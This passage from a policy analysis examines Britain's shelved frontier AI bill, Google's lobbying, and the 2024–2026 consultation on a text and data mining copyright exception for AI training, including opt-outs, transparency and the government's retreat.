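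A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI was not a regulator. It called for measures including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Britain relied on sector-based oversight and on advanced models built in the United States (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).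 Officials were also afraid that AISI would lose its early access if there were a new regulator. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Both sides accept that Britain can test the most powerful models only because their developers allow it. Reynolds doesn't want to put that cooperation at risk. The committee thinks it is too fragile to rely on. Narayan's colleagues spent weeks negotiating with the laboratories, which suggests the committee has a point.

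### Google's part in it

Google got what it wanted on sector regulation, but it had asked the government to continue an existing policy that MPs also supported. Its influence on the frontier bill is harder to rule out. Five weeks after the paper came out, Kyle met Google and four other companies to discuss investment and regulation, and the public record doesn't show what the companies told him.

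The other explanations fit the dates better. DSIT renewed its promise to legislate in January 2025, well after it could have read Google's paper, and the reported delay came just after Trump took office. Adding copyright made the bill slower and more contentious. The present government's main argument also differs from Google's. Google warned that Britain could lose investment and talent, whereas Reynolds is worried about losing access to American models, which Google's recommendation never mentioned. Google had asked for careful rules, so ministers went further than its paper openly asked when they shelved the bill altogether.

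## The copyright exception: from the paper to the consultation and its outcome

Britain's text and data mining (TDM) exception for non-commercial research dates from 2014. It lets a scientist with lawful access to journal articles copy them for computer analysis without asking the publishers, provided the scientist credits the source where practicable. It does not cover a company training a commercial AI model. Some developers have relied on another exception, for temporary copies such as those a web browser stores, but these copies must be transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own. Developers covered by neither exception need a licence to download copyrighted works in Britain, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

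These rules apply only to copying that takes place in Britain. Large AI companies told the government that they train their general-purpose models abroad, usually in the United States. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, can therefore train its models under American law. A British exception might change where companies train their models, but it would have much less effect on whether they use British works.

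The Conservative government proposed a much broader exception in June 2022. It would have covered TDM for any purpose, and rights holders could not have opted out. Musicians and publishers protested, and in February 2023 a minister told MPs that the plan would not go ahead. A month later, Patrick Vallance recommended enabling TDM. The government then tried to get AI companies and rights holders to agree on a voluntary code, but gave up in early 2024. Google cited Vallance's recommendation in its paper but did not mention the abandoned exception or the failure to agree on a code.

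### Three markets, three different rules

Google wrote that allowing commercial TDM would help Britain "catch up with other markets such as the US, Singapore and EU". These markets have very different laws.

| Market | Rule | Can rights holders opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use: courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market | No formal opt-out; the outcome depends on the case |
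| Singapore | An exception for computational data analysis, commercial or not, given lawful access | No |
| EU | One exception for scientific research and another for any purpose, both requiring lawful access | Yes, from the general exception; for online works the opt-out must be machine-readable |

Google did not say which of these it wanted, and it did not mention opt-outs. The EU's general exception would let a British novelist refuse to have a developer train on her books, but Singapore's would not. In the United States, she might have to sue to find out whether she could. More than 70 copyright cases over AI had reportedly begun there by March 2026, and the courts had not yet settled the rule that Google was asking Britain to catch up with.

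On the same page, Google advised Britain to differ from the EU on frontier AI. The EU's TDM exception and its AI Act are connected, although it is consistent to support one and oppose the other. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. If Britain copied only the TDM exception, developers could mine copyrighted works without the disclosure the EU requires.

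### The consultation

The government ran the copyright consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It wanted rights holders to control and charge for the use of their work, developers to have easy and lawful access to training material, and both sides to have clearer rules. It offered four options and preferred option 3.

| Option | Change to the law | Respondents in favour | Google's view |
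|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10% | Too unclear |
| 1 | Licences required in all cases | 81% | Would make Britain much less competitive |
| 2 | Broad TDM exception without an opt-out | Fewest of the four | "Most competitive" |
| 3 | TDM exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | 3% | Acceptable if amended |

Matt Clifford's Action Plan came out four weeks after the consultation opened, so the published plan can't have prompted it. But Clifford had kept ministers informed, and they may have known what he would recommend. In recommendation 24, he urged the government to make its text and data mining rules at least as competitive as those of the EU, the only one of the three markets Google cited with a formal opt-out.

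### Google's case and the replies

In its February 2025 response, Google called option 2 the most competitive but accepted that rights holders should have "choice and control". It therefore asked for an amended option 3, with lighter transparency requirements and an extra exception for commercial research. The Startup Coalition, which Google helps to fund, argued for option 2, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

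The extra exception for commercial research could matter more than the compromise. Option 3 already covered TDM for any purpose, so a separate exception would add something only if it applied to works whose owners had opted out. Google did not define commercial research. If the term included developing a new model at a company like DeepMind, the exception could take away much of the choice that Google said rights holders should have.

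Google argued that training is a "non-expressive" use of a work. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and learns the statistical relationships between them. Google said that the finished model contains no copies of the texts and that nobody reads or enjoys them during training. It thought that copyright shouldn't cover such uses, but that British law was unclear and needed an exception for commercial use to settle the matter.

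Many rights holders replied that the law was already clear and that developers had to buy licences. The Society of Authors blamed the government's proposals for creating uncertainty and damaging the licensing market. The rights holders have the better argument on copying, because a developer makes copies when it downloads and prepares the data, whatever is left in the model afterwards. Google conceded that training may involve temporary copying "in a technical sense".

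The law is less clear about finished models. In Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI, the High Court ruled that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability's image generator did. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). A Munich court held that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics. A TDM exception would not settle whether finished models infringe, because it would permit copying during training but not the import or sale of a model that contains infringing copies.

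Google cited an experiment on an image model to show that memorisation is very rare. The researchers made 500 attempts to extract each of 350,000 training images, or 175 million attempts in total, and obtained 94 near duplicates. They therefore recovered about one image in 3,700. That is still rare, but the rate per image is more useful to a photographer than the rate per attempt. The rate for a typical image would probably be lower, because the researchers picked the images that appeared most often in the training data.

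Google argued that "training on the open web must be free". It said that a right to refuse is not a right to be paid, and that no single work has unique value among billions. It cited an economic study based on Euler's theorem. Under this theorem, if doubling every input doubles the output, paying each input according to its marginal contribution uses up exactly the value of the output. Data doesn't fit this model well, because developers can reuse it without limit. Google concluded that the price of any one work would be "a pure bargaining issue".

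That may be right, but it doesn't make the fair price zero. A streaming service could drop almost any one song without losing subscribers, and it still pays for its catalogue. The usual solution is collective licensing, where one organisation sells the rights to many works. Google objected that such organisations could not cover the many web pages whose owners are unknown. This is a serious practical problem for the open web, but a much smaller one for books or recorded music, whose owners are easier to find.

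AI companies already license some content. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. Google has a deal with Reddit to train on users' posts. UK Music feared that an opt-out exception would cost the industry millions in licensing revenue, since companies would have less reason to pay for work they could use for free. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few existing deals had benefited individual creators, so keeping the present law would not guarantee them much income either.

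### Would the opt-out work?

Google wanted rights holders to opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. Since September 2023 publishers have been able to keep their sites from being used to improve Gemini by blocking Google-Extended in this file. Google said this did not affect a site's ranking in its search results. It cited research by the Reuters Institute in Oxford that found nearly a quarter of news publishers blocked Google's AI crawler and half blocked OpenAI's.

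The government said in the consultation that robots.txt could block whole sites but not individual works. Google replied that robots.txt could also block single pages and files. This helps a newspaper that runs its own website, but not a photographer who blocks AI crawlers on her site if a magazine that bought her picture allows them on its own. The government suggested that her opt-out might have to cover the magazine's copy too. Google rejected this, saying that developers should not have to "police the internet" and that there is no register of copyright works to check against.

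Rights holders wanted to reserve their rights in a work wherever a copy appears, while Google offered a way to do so only for the copy at a particular web address. Google's approach is much easier for developers to follow, but it leaves individual creators with little control over copies on other people's sites. Some respondents also complained about crawlers that hide their identity to get around such blocks.

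Other AI developers objected instead that if opting out were easy, so many copyright owners would do it that the exception would be of little use. Sony Music argued that if opting out were hard, option 3 would amount to option 2. The UK Government later analysed both possibilities but could not predict how many works would remain available. Large companies could replace missing material with other sources more easily than start-ups could, which may be one reason Google was more willing than the Startup Coalition to accept an opt-out.

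### Transparency

More than 90% of those who answered the question wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material. Google warned that disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help attackers, and said it was impossible to keep a summary of the constantly changing web up to date. It pointed out that courts can already order disclosure in a particular dispute. But a creator who doesn't know whether a company used her work has little basis for bringing an expensive case.

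Google's objection is reasonable if developers must list every work. A single web page can contain text, photographs and music with different owners, and there is often no reliable record of who they are. The objection is weaker against a general summary, which the EU has required since August 2025 and California since January 2026. A summary also doesn't need updating every time the web changes, because it describes data the developer has already collected. Some respondents proposed a compromise in which developers would publish a list of sources and give details of individual works to rights holders who ask.

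Google also wanted users who deliberately prompt a model to copy protected work to bear the liability. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns EU law and doesn't bind British courts.

### Would an exception bring investment?

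In its response, Google argued that it was "no coincidence" that AI had taken root in countries with flexible copyright rules, and named Japan and Singapore. This is hard to believe because, according to its September paper, the United States and China developed 90% of the world's large language models in 2023, which leaves at most a tenth for Japan, Singapore and everyone else. American fair use may have helped, but the United States also has far more capital and computing power.

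DeepMind trained AlphaFold, Google's favourite example of AI in science, on data that scientists had shared openly, so copyright did not hold that research back either.

The government concluded in March 2026 that it was unclear whether reform would attract significant investment. Developers also consider energy prices and computing resources when choosing a country, which weakens Google's economic case. An exception was most likely to benefit small British companies that adapt existing models, because they find it harder to move their work overseas.

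### Did Google shape the consultation?

The London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists argued that Google had shaped the consultation, citing similarities between its wording and that of Google's paper. The timing makes this possible, since the paper came out three months earlier. But "text and data mining" and "legal certainty" had been standard terms in this debate for years, and the Conservatives had proposed a commercial exception in 2022.

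In its response, Google wrote that uncertainty over copyright was "hindering innovation and undermining the UK's broader ambitions for AI". Clifford had used nearly the same words in recommendation 24 a few weeks earlier.

The content of option 3 is better evidence, and it suggests that Google had little influence on the option's design. The government modelled the option on EU law and added transparency measures that Google opposed. The government also called robots.txt inadequate and left out the commercial research exception. Google considered the result only "a minor improvement" on existing law. Google may still have helped persuade ministers that some commercial exception was necessary, but other AI companies wanted one too.

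### Parliament and the retreat

While the consultation was open, copyright became the main dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was otherwise about matters such as data sharing. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led a campaign to make AI companies disclose the works they used. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the hundreds of artists who supported her. The House of Lords repeatedly voted for versions of her proposal in the spring of 2025, and the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed them each time.

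The Act became law in June 2025 without a disclosure duty or a TDM exception, but it required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI. By then ministers were already backing away from option 3. In May, sources close to Peter Kyle had said it was only one of several possibilities, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

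The government received 11,520 responses to the consultation. 91% of respondents supported either option 0 or option 1, neither of which would have created a new exception. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, because most were rights holders or from the creative industries, and many sent template letters. But the responses showed ministers that the opposition was well organised and that few people were prepared to defend the government's compromise.

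On 18 March 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The government rejected option 2 "at this time" and promised to gather more evidence. Its impact assessment was not a full cost-benefit analysis because of gaps in the evidence, as Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. A critic quoted in Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* accused ministers of failing to take a side. The criticism is fair, although the government had already suffered politically for choosing a side before it had the evidence.

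DLA Piper (2026) concluded that there was no longer any proposal for a specific AI training exception. The government was still studying a narrower exception for science and research, perhaps with another for public interest uses such as online safety. The research exception, as sketched in March, might help a British biotech company analyse journal articles, but it would not cover training general-purpose models, so Google could not use it to train Gemini. The government could also exclude models whose output competes with the original works.

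### Since March 2026

Andy Burnham's new government did not take up the question quickly. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported fresh calls in July for intellectual property to be better represented in government. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition started by Phelan, called for a legal duty to disclose training data. It passed 10,000 signatures, and ministers had to respond in August. They said they were considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control their work online, and repeated that they would change copyright law only if they were confident the changes would work.

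British law on text and data mining has not changed since Google called for "swift action" in September 2024. On 13 October 2026, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask when the government would publish its review of creators' control and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).
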